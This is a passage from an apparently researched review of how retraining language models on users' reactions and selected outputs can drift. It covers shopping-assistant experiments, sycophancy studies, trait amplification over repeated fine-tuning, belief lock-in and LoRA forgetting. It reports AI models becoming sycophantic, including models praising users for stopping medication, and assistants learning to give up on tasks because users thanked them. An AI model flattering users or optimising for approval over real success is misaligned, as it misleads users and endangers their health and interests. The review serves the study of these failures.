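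Hardt's two results also leave out users' selection of outputs, an important part of a chatbot's loop. One result concerns models that predict reactions, and the other concerns models that imitate generated text without anyone selecting it. According to *Success Can Still Fail* (2026), training on outputs that users have selected can concentrate a model on preferred outputs and reduce its variety. Hardt also assumes that every relevant kind of case keeps appearing in the data, which a log of the model's own outputs can't guarantee.

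Cursor's developers, Williams and colleagues, and Hardt disagree mainly about questions that experiments can help answer. Does a good reaction show that an answer was good, or only that it pleased the user? Do tendencies keep growing from round to round, or level off? Does training only an adapter limit the drift? Whose signals does the model learn from, and can a small group of users steer it? How well have safeguards such as reference data and KL penalties worked in tests?

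## Does a user's reaction show whether the answer was good?

A user can react well to a bad answer out of politeness, because they can't see that the task failed, or because they enjoyed reading it. These causes need different remedies. Interpreting reactions more accurately can help detect politeness, but it can't supply facts the user didn't have. If the user sincerely enjoyed a bad answer, even a correct interpretation of their reaction won't show that the answer was bad.

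### Who should choose the lessons?

Kongsilp's shopping assistant provides the most direct evidence, because the simulated shop records whether each purchase was right. The experiments, published in November 2026, consist of 127 runs of the nightly loop and vary who decides which attempts the assistant trains on. The first comparison used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and lasted 14 days. Each morning the assistant took a test of 50 shopping requests it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched the requests.

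| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's record of the true outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The model, judging its own work | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The model, also hearing the user's words | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 | 2.2 |

The user in this comparison spoke plainly but stayed silent a fifth of the time, and said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. This feedback produced at most seven lessons per run, all correct. Three of the five runs reached scores between 54 and 61, while the other two ended between 14 and 19.

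In the first week, a model judging its own work improved almost as fast as one trained on true outcomes. It reached 55, then lost half of that in the second week. Giving it the user's words didn't help. Five runs of that kind continued for a year and ended at an average of 5, while a run trained on true outcomes ended at 61. In the two-week runs, between 17% and 47% of the training examples that self-judging models chose were failed attempts.

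The assistant mostly learned to finish a purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of the test requests, and those purchases scored 67 on average, for an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something on 99% of the requests, and those purchases scored 63 on average, for an overall score of about 62. The results may not carry over to subtler skills.

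### Thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp then used the separate frozen model that reads users' reactions to choose the lessons. With the plain-spoken user, the first version of this model did about as well as the error-free verdicts, averaging 40. The next experiment used an improved version and a more realistic user. When the assistant bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, sometimes thanking it warmly.

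One such shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The assistant bought nothing, but the shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this reaction its top score, with 92% confidence, and the assistant trained on the attempt that night.

Three of the five runs collapsed this way. In each, the assistant was trained on the first night on one to three attempts in which it had politely given up. Its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. Once the assistant stops buying things, all its attempts fail, but some users still thank it for trying, and those failed attempts become its next training examples. Failed attempts made up at least 96% of the training examples in these three runs. The other two runs reached scores of 55 and 57.

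A larger model reading the reactions might have made the same mistake. Kongsilp trained the reader to copy a model about fifty times its size. In a test, that larger model misread about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written them itself.

Kongsilp therefore had the next version of the reader check first whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On 2,622 reactions from the earlier runs, this version misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% before. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

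With this reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on its first night. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, no better than self-judging.

Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures, but they got about two lessons a day, compared with twenty for runs trained on true outcomes. This scarcity may explain the result, although some earlier runs learned from even fewer lessons and held their gains, at least for the two weeks they lasted. Limiting a run trained on true outcomes to two lessons a day would show whether scarcity was the cause, but Kongsilp hasn't done this yet.

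Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed run can produce only failures. The first night is a fairer test, since all runs start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

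### Failures the user cannot see

The user in the shopping experiment always knew whether the purchase was right. For the last experiment, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Success depends on the final state of that database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers.

The reader understood these customers correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. In one failure, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer ended the conversation with "That is all I needed."

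After 30 days of such lessons, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of the test tasks on average, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the score, to 13%, perhaps because most of those lessons came from one kind of task. With three runs in each group, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clear on airline tasks, which both groups had practised, where the models trained on true outcomes completed 35% and those trained on reactions completed 2%.

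How well a customer's thanks indicated success depended on the task. Before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. On airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so thanks were a sign of failure. The right response to some airline requests is to refuse them, which may explain why customers so rarely showed approval after successes. Peng and colleagues found a similar problem in ChatGPT's logs, where users complained about justified refusals.

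Kongsilp's models are tiny, all the users are simulated, and most comparisons rest on three to five runs. A larger model might withstand a few bad training examples. Kongsilp also wrote the simulated shopper, and so chose how often it gives up politely. The labelling guide for the last reader included a give-up almost identical to the loafer shopper's, which makes that reader's success on the shopper less impressive. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench.

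However, *GAUGE* (2026), a study with human raters, points the same way. Its panel rated conversations with agents that carry out tasks. Of the conversations rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so satisfaction ratings did not distinguish successes from failures. Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were hardly more informative. An automatic judge with information on whether the agent had resolved the task did better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all those it judged.

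Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. Actions also avoid the problem of politeness, because a shopper who politely gives up still hasn't bought anything. But a return may take weeks, and a company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor does, will have released many new versions by then.

### Liking an answer that agrees

Personal advice can't be checked against a database, but other people's judgement offers a rough standard. An extended version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

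In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Some participants read an AI answer that took the writer's side, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to treat some participants' behaviour as reasonable and justified, and others' as unreasonable and unjustified.

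Across the three experiments, participants rated the agreeing answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first two experiments, these were the worse answers by the forum's standard. People who had talked to the agreeing version about their own conflict were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants often called the agreeing model objective or fair, which suggests many hadn't noticed the flattery.

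The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and included no neutral answer, so participants may have preferred agreement partly because they disliked being scolded. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral answers as agreement. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so those ratings show that participants liked agreement, but not necessarily that they liked bad advice. Participants also had a real or imagined personal stake, but Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had none and still slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user.

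Logs from a live product show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in conversations that might weaken a user's own judgement or control. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. The ratings cover whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

Users sometimes praise harmful answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS, another large collection of conversations, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. In both, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from users trying to get round safety training, who praised the model to encourage harmful answers.

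### Stars, clicks and comments

Some kinds of reaction have these faults more than others. An early study at eBay, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), compared two kinds while trying to improve a system that translates product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers had rated translations from one to five stars about 148,000 times.

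The shoppers' star ratings had almost no relation to the quality of the translation. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the shoppers'. One title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. The shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or the purchase. But the experts hardly agreed with each other either, so the task was hard for anyone.

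Training the translation system directly on users' star ratings gave the same result as training it on randomly shuffled ratings. Training it to imitate only the five-star translations worked barely better than using a random selection of the same size. The five-star translations raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 28.4 to 34.4, and the random selection raised it to 34.2. The system had never seen product titles before, and seeing some improved it regardless of their rating.

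The more useful signal came from searches. A shopper typed a query in Spanish and clicked on one of the translated titles, and training then rewarded words in the translation that matched the query. For someone who had searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), it favoured "candado" over "cerradura", another word for lock. The score for matching shoppers' queries was 68 with this reward and 63 when training on logged translations without it. BLEU was almost the same, at 34.5 and 34.4.

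Implicit signals therefore beat star ratings here, but they mainly improved the quality that the reward measured. Unlike most reactions, this signal could not be influenced by politeness or a pleasing answer, because shoppers chose their search words before they saw the translation.

Comments in a chat carry more information than stars or clicks but, like them, come after the answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most in the logs, write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they trained both models with KTO on good and bad marks alone. The table gives the results for data from WildChat.

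| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on good and bad marks | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench by about half a point but lowered them on WildBench, by 5 points for Vicuna and 20 for Mistral. With data from LMSYS, Vicuna gained 0.15 points on MT-Bench and Mistral gained nothing, and both again did worse on WildBench.

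The KTO results were also mixed, and the labels were unreliable. GPT-4o-mini had assigned them, and when Liu and colleagues read whole conversations themselves, they agreed with its choice of praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time.

The drop on WildBench may come from the same mismatch as in the tenant's emails, because the new answer responds to a complaint that the training prompt leaves out. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that training on wishes that users leave unstated makes a model follow clear instructions less closely, and most of WildBench's instructions are clear.

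GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, and its scores may also understate the benefit. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that, in tests on synthetic data, an LLM judge preferred answers that a model wrote without the user's feedback, even though answers written with it resolved more of the problems. If the same happened on WildBench, the complaints did less damage than the scores suggest.

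### When a reaction is informative

Users' reactions carry some information about whether an answer is correct. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on WildChat users' reactions and tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may have the more attractive style. The larger version chose the correct answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another benchmark, RewardBench, seven of the eight scored higher than it did. Its result on RM-Bench can't be attributed to users' reactions alone, because it started from a newer base model than the conventional models and some of its training labels came from the labelling model's own judgment.

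Reactions are most useful when a good answer depends on what the user wants. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied a tool that writes research reports tailored to each user. Four language models had the same background information as the users, including the users' papers, and tried to predict which parts of the output the users would dislike. The models did no better than always guessing the more common answer, so the users' reactions contained information that these models couldn't infer.

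Reactions are also informative when the user can check the result immediately. A shopper knows whether the shoes are the right size, and a programmer can see whether a suggested line is the one they were about to type. Reactions are much weaker evidence about a database the user can't see, advice on a quarrel, or a fact the user asked about because they didn't know it. A single thumbs-up can cover both content the user can check and content they can't. The tenant, for example, can tell that an email to the landlord is too long, but perhaps not whether it describes the landlord's legal duties correctly.

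None of these studies retrained a model on real people's reactions over many rounds while independently checking whether its work was correct. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) provides part of the setup for such a test. It replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people, kept the same agent and success check, and asked the people afterwards how well the agent had done. A full test would train one copy of the agent on those people's reactions and another on the success check, give both the same amount of training, and return both to the same people for many rounds.

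## Does repeated retraining strengthen a trait or leave it unchanged?

If users slightly prefer agreeable answers, one round of retraining makes a model slightly more agreeable, and the next round starts from that model's answers. Small preferences can add up to a large change when they determine which outputs the model learns from. When a model only imitates its predecessor's outputs, a trait usually fades or stays about the same.

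### The effect of one round

Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for what one round does to a trait. It builds on the weight e^(βr) that KL-penalised training gives an answer with reward r, where a larger β again means a stronger push. Let g be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's share of all answers then changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance measures how closely the trait and the weight e^(βr) go together among the old model's answers, and Z is the average weight. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change equals

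p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the trait's old share, m₁ the average weight of answers with the trait and m₀ the average weight of answers without it. The trait grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are agreeable, and each has 1.5 times the weight of a non-agreeable answer. The average weight is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, so the share of agreeable answers rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.07, from 20% to about 27%.

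A rare trait's share rises very little at first because of the factor p(1 − p). If 1% of answers are agreeable, the same preference raises their share to 1.5%, a change that a developer comparing two versions could easily miss.

A trait can also grow even when users usually dislike it. Suppose every correction of a user's mistake earns a reward of 1, while answers that agree with the mistake earn 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so agreeing earns 0.5 on average. With β at 0.1, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 19%. With β at 1, it raises the share to 59%, because the exponential gives the few highly rated answers much more weight than the rest. Under strong training, the outcome depends mainly on how common the trait is among the best-rated outputs.

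Shapira and colleagues trace such rewards to the people who supply the ratings. They suspect that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. Chatbot users who click thumbs-up are also rating answers to their own prompts, but the researchers did not test the idea.

The researchers tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of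 candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the formula predicts. On most of these prompts, therefore, selecting more strongly for reward would have made the model more honest.

### Many rounds of selection

Image generators provide a simple example of repeated selection. Midjourney shows users four images and lets them pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains images that users picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if each new model trains on the outputs that users picked from the previous model.

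In their model, the system generates K candidates, and the user picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is how much the user likes it. The next model learns to reproduce the picked outputs. If there are very many candidates, the probability of an output y changes from round t to the next according to

p(y, t+1) = p(y, t) × e^(r(y)) / (average of e^r in round t).

Each round of selection weights the probability of each output by e^r, as KL-penalised training does with β = 1, although no one calculates a reward and the model isn't trained on the rejected candidates. These weights multiply across rounds, so ten rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of KL-penalised training with the reward multiplied by ten.

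The table continues the example in which agreeable answers start at 20% and each has 1.5 times the weight of any other answer. A user choosing between one agreeable answer and one other therefore picks the agreeable one 60% of the time. In the last column, half of each round's training data comes from the original mix.

| Round | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, half original data |
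|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 35% | 28% |
| 7 | 81% | 49% | 29% |
| 10 | 94% | 64% | 29% |

With many candidates, even the trait that started at 1% and gained half a point in the first round would reach 37% by the tenth round. The preference of 1.5 to 1 is an assumption, and Sharma and colleagues' paid raters favoured agreement by at most about 56 to 44, or 1.27 to 1. At that strength, agreeable answers would pass 50% in the sixth round instead of the fourth, if the preference stayed constant.

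Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model retrained without outside data eventually produces only the best-liked outputs the first model could produce. Each round's gain depends on how much the rewards of the current outputs vary, so progress slows as the outputs become more alike. The same process therefore amplifies a popular trait and reduces variety.

Mixing in original data limits the trait's growth but doesn't prevent it. The share of agreeable answers starts at 20% and settles at 29% if half the training data comes from the original mix, or at 77% if only a tenth does. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a more general result: if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data, however many rounds follow. K is the number of outputs in each choice, so for a choice among four images the share must be less than a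 quarter. The example in the table exceeds this limit and settles anyway, so staying below it is sufficient but not necessary.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, using an image classifier in place of users. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the generator produced little else after ten rounds of selection. In a second test, the classifier favoured images it could classify with confidence, whatever their class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier recognises some more easily than others. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" in a similar way. When real photographs made up two thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while, then levelled off.

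### When users' tastes change too

In these calculations, users want the same thing in every round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' tastes change too, moving them slightly towards the average of the new model's outputs after each round.

If all the training data is picked outputs, this system can settle on any single output, so that the model produces only that output and users want only that output. If one output starts far enough ahead of the others, both in the model and in users' tastes, the system always settles on it. The researchers call this "winner lock-in".

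In experiments on CIFAR-10, when simulated users initially wanted aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially wanted cats, cats came to dominate. These runs provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes. Users already wanted the class that came to dominate, and their tastes shifted by only 1% of the remaining gap each round, so Ferbach and colleagues' model with fixed tastes would predict much the same result. Changing how fast tastes shifted did not alter the lock-in either.

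Real photographs again had a strong effect. When they made up 90% of the data, the ten classes stayed close to equal whether users initially wanted aeroplanes or cats. When half the data was real, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each fell from about 10% of the images to between 6% and 8% by round 20.

Wei and colleagues proved that, with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. Their proof is not a practical guide to how much is enough. Even for very weak preferences, it applies only if picked outputs make up less than a sixth of the data. For preferences as strong as those in the experiments, the limit falls to about one picked output in ten billion, yet the loop in the experiments was stable at one in ten. The researchers acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

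Feedback loops may change people's beliefs as well as their tastes. Qiu, He and colleagues propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them to other people with added authority, and then learn from the strengthened beliefs, until a population becomes confident of something false.

Their mathematical model has many users trying to estimate an unknown number. Each makes noisy measurements and also consults an AI that combines all the users' current estimates. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI learns from their excessive confidence. Let n be the number of users, a the AI's trust in each user and b each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting someone else's estimate as much as one's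 own. The group locks in a false answer if

n × a × b > 1.

With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough to meet the condition. New measurements keep arriving, but the double-counted confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs them. Qiu and colleagues caution that the condition may not be as easy to meet as it looks for a product with millions of users, because people give each individual opinion less weight as a group gets larger, and because some users check facts elsewhere.

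They also ran a simulation with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each held an opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum Change My View, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, the copies consulted another copy, presented as an expert, that summarised the hundred opinions. On all four topics, the opinions started out varied and ended up clustered near one extreme. But the simulation did not retrain any model, and language models instructed to trust an expert may change their opinions more easily than people do.

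The evidence from real chats comes from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If chatbots feed people's beliefs back to them, this variety should fall over time, and it should fall faster after each release of a new model version that has learned from more recent users.

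The first prediction had mixed results. On these value-laden topics, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The second prediction was better supported, since the trend on the main measure turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. The team then looked at the most active 1% of users to check whether the change came simply from different people using the site. Among these users, variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

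Even the clearer result has other possible explanations. A new version of GPT differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent data, and any of them could change what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know what caused the drops. The logs also don't show what OpenAI trained the new versions on, so it is an assumption that users influenced them.

### When models learn from each other

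Many models train partly on the outputs of other models, as Phi 3 did on GPT-4's answers in Shi and colleagues' experiments. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) found that, in such cases, picking outputs to suit a model's users can make the model suit them less.

Researchers trained two image generators side by side for 54 rounds. Simulated users of the first liked warm colours, and those of the second liked cool ones. Half of each model's training images were real, and half were generated images picked according to these tastes. The researchers then added 2,000 picked images to the first model's 8,000 per round. This made the first model's users happier when no more than 30% of the generated images in its training data came from the second model. When the share was larger, the addition made them less happy, because many of the added images reflected the taste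 for cool colours.

This reversal is easy to understand, since the two groups of users wanted opposite things. Zhang and colleagues also describe a mathematical example in which the selected data pushes in a helpful direction but the interaction between the models still lowers the score. That example is less convincing, because repeating its update rule moves the two models further apart each round, and they never reach the lower-scoring state.

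A small test with text found a weaker effect. The team fitted two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with separate LoRA adapters, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, and trained each only on material from the other. Each improved on the other's kind of text but hardly changed on its own kind. A trait that selection strengthens in one setting may therefore not appear when the model is tested in another.

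### Seven traits, trained again and again

The broadest experiment on language models is Roe, Sanderson and colleagues' *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The team studied seven traits:

- sycophancy
- misalignment, here in the form of reckless financial advice
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
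- "bliss", a gushing, mystical manner
- pessimism about shares in the chip company NVIDIA.

Roe and colleagues first gave a model one of these traits by training it on a small set of examples. This seeded model then generated the training data for the next model, and each later model did the same for its successor. All training used LoRA adapters. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100, in its answers to twelve prompts. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth round or later.

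The first method was supervised training on answers to people asking for advice about work, health and everyday decisions. Each round started from the initial model, so a trait could pass to the next model only through the text. Traits mostly faded or held steady, and the exceptions depended on small details of the setup. The "lucky" trait grew when the team used 24 examples to seed the model and generated 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. Generating more answers per round preserved traits, in some cases for at least 20 rounds, but did not strengthen them.

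The team then tried to reproduce the cases of amplification with new random numbers. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 attempts that started from the same seeded model, and in one of 170 when the team retrained the seeded model as well.

For the second method, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate what might happen as AI-written text spreads online and enters future training data. Roe and colleagues tested the three traits that suited this format on four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twelve of the 270 runs showed amplification.

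In most of the amplified runs, the models also stopped making sense. One "lucky" model ended up answering in long strings of emojis. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural protection, because nobody would keep using such a model. The strongly sycophantic models were a troubling exception. They became repetitive but remained fluent, and they praised users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

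The third method was DPO. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the newest model and the rejected one from the initial model. Each round continued training the previous round's model instead of starting afresh. This time "lucky" and "bliss" grew reliably over a wide range of settings, and in some runs approached the top of the scale. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The models mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. The traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, which differed only slightly from the newest one.

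When each round of DPO restarted from the initial model, the amplification mostly disappeared. It showed up only with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per round instead of at most 160, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round.

| Training | Start of each round | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | Initial model | Mostly faded or held steady |
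| Imitating answers (hopelessness only) | Previous model | Grew in a few settings, much as it did with restarts |
| Imitating documents | Initial model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Imitating documents | Previous model | No significant growth in the one small model tested |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly held steady |
| DPO | Previous model | Grew reliably for "lucky" and "bliss" |

The DPO pairs always marked the newer model's answer as better, without any user choosing it. Roe and colleagues defend this as a simplified picture of users who like a trait or grow used to it, as in Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis. Real users would sometimes prefer the older answer, and they might turn against a trait once it became extreme, as many ChatGPT users did in April 2025. Roe and colleagues also name sycophancy as a likely candidate for growth through users' feedback, but it was not among the four traits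 they tested with DPO.

### Why selection adds up and imitation mostly doesn't

Roe and colleagues' findings on imitation are compatible with the theory of selection. If users like all outputs equally, every output has the same weight in Ferbach and colleagues' formula, and the next model is identical to the last. Imitation alone should therefore leave a trait unchanged, apart from random variation.

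Chance affects small samples more than large ones. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, and the share in a sample of 1,000 by less than two. This may be why the traits grew mainly in runs with few answers per round, and why the growth rarely recurred when the runs were repeated with new random numbers. Imperfect copying can explain the fading. If each model starts from scratch and only partly learns its predecessor's trait, the trait will weaken with each generation.

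In DPO, every pair moves the model towards the newer answers and away from the older ones, so the gains accumulate if each round continues from the last. The trait didn't grow when a model kept training on its own documents without any preference between them, so continued training is not enough by itself. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, which combined selection with continued training, harmful behaviour became more extreme.

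Restarting may protect a model less than Roe and colleagues' results suggest. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, the trait passes from one model to the next through the data, so a fresh model that learned the selected outputs perfectly would inherit its predecessor's traits in full, and the next round of selection would strengthen them. Roe and colleagues' restarted models trained on at most a few hundred pairs, probably too few to catch up with their predecessors. The brief rise in the run with 600 pairs also suggests this.

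Restarting also changed both the model that training started from and the model that changes were measured from. Restarted runs used the initial model for both, while continued runs used the previous round's model. In the treaty example, the choice of which model to measure from decided the outcome. A run that started from the previous round's model but measured changes from the initial one would show which of the two differences protects against growth.

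None of these studies let real people's choices select a language model's outputs round after round, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The mathematical analyses assume a fixed preference or a simple rule for how it changes, Wei and colleagues simulated their users, and Roe and colleagues assumed that newer is always better. A direct test could start with a model that goes along with users' mistakes 20% of the time, show people two answers to each prompt, and train on their choices for ten rounds. In each round, one copy would continue from the previous round's model and another would restart from the initial one. A third would train on answers picked at random, to measure how much the trait changes without selection. If people chose the agreeable answer 60% of the time when only one of the two was agreeable, and the model learned to reproduce their choices exactly, it would go along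 with mistakes 64% of the time by the tenth round. If the actual figure stayed well below that, either people had begun choosing the agreeable answer less often as the trait grew or the model had only partly learned their preferences, and their recorded choices would show which.

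## Does training only an adapter limit the drift?

An adapter is easy to undo. If a month of retraining makes an assistant sycophantic, its developer can switch off the adapter to restore the original model immediately, or train a new adapter on cleaner data. If each user has a private adapter, deleting one affects only that person. But this helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. The evidence is mixed on whether an adapter drifts less in the first place.

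The argument that training only an adapter limits drift is based on the low rank of LoRA's updates. An adapter of rank 8 can change a weight matrix along at most eight directions, so it may have enough capacity to learn a task but not to change much else.

### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known evidence comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model, on code and on mathematics, adjusting either all its weights or only an adapter of rank 16, 64 or 256. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science unrelated to the training.

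After training on about 110,000 programming questions and answers, the fully trained model scored 41.4% on those general tests, and the model with a rank-64 adapter scored 50.9%. But the adapter model also learned less, solving 41.7% of a set of programming problems after four passes through the data, while full training reached 49.7% after eight. Only the rank-256 adapter matched full training, at 49.8%, and it still forgot less. In mathematics, the rank-256 adapter barely reduced forgetting. After sixteen passes, the general score was 56.7% with the adapter and 55.9% with full training.

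Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so forgetting should be compared between models that have learned equally well. Compared this way, LoRA forgot less than full training when the models were trained on code, but more when they were trained on mathematics. Forgetting also tended to increase with longer training, which is a concern for a loop that never stops training.

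LoRA also preserved more variety than full fine-tuning. When the researchers drew fifty solutions to each programming problem, the original model gave the most distinct solutions, the LoRA models gave fewer, and the fully fine-tuned model gave the fewest.

Later work has partly confirmed these results. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks. The models trained with LoRA forgot less than the fully fine-tuned ones, even when both had learned a task equally well. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained a rank-32 adapter for the newer Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event. The model got better at sorting, and its scores for general knowledge, science and following instructions stayed close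 to those of the model without the adapter.

But Ashkboos and colleagues were looking for adapters like that. They tried many training settings and kept the five runs that beat the frozen model on every measure. Four of the five used the same low learning rate, so each update changed the weights only a little. They could also have missed a small drop in performance, because the frozen model's score on the science test varied between 48% and 57% over three attempts.

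Other results are less favourable. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model trained with ordinary LoRA still lost much of its performance outside the new task, and that penalising movement away from the original weights recovered about four percentage points. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA caused slightly more forgetting than full training in one comparison (6.6 against 5.3, where lower is better) and less in another (0.4 against 2.7).

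### What a low rank leaves open

Rank limits how many directions an adapter can change, but not how far it can move the weights along them. Multiplying the matrix BA by a hundred leaves its rank the same. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a simplified mathematical model of a language model's attention layers. The analysis suggests that forgetting sets in fairly abruptly once the change exceeds a certain size, and that the number of layers also matters.

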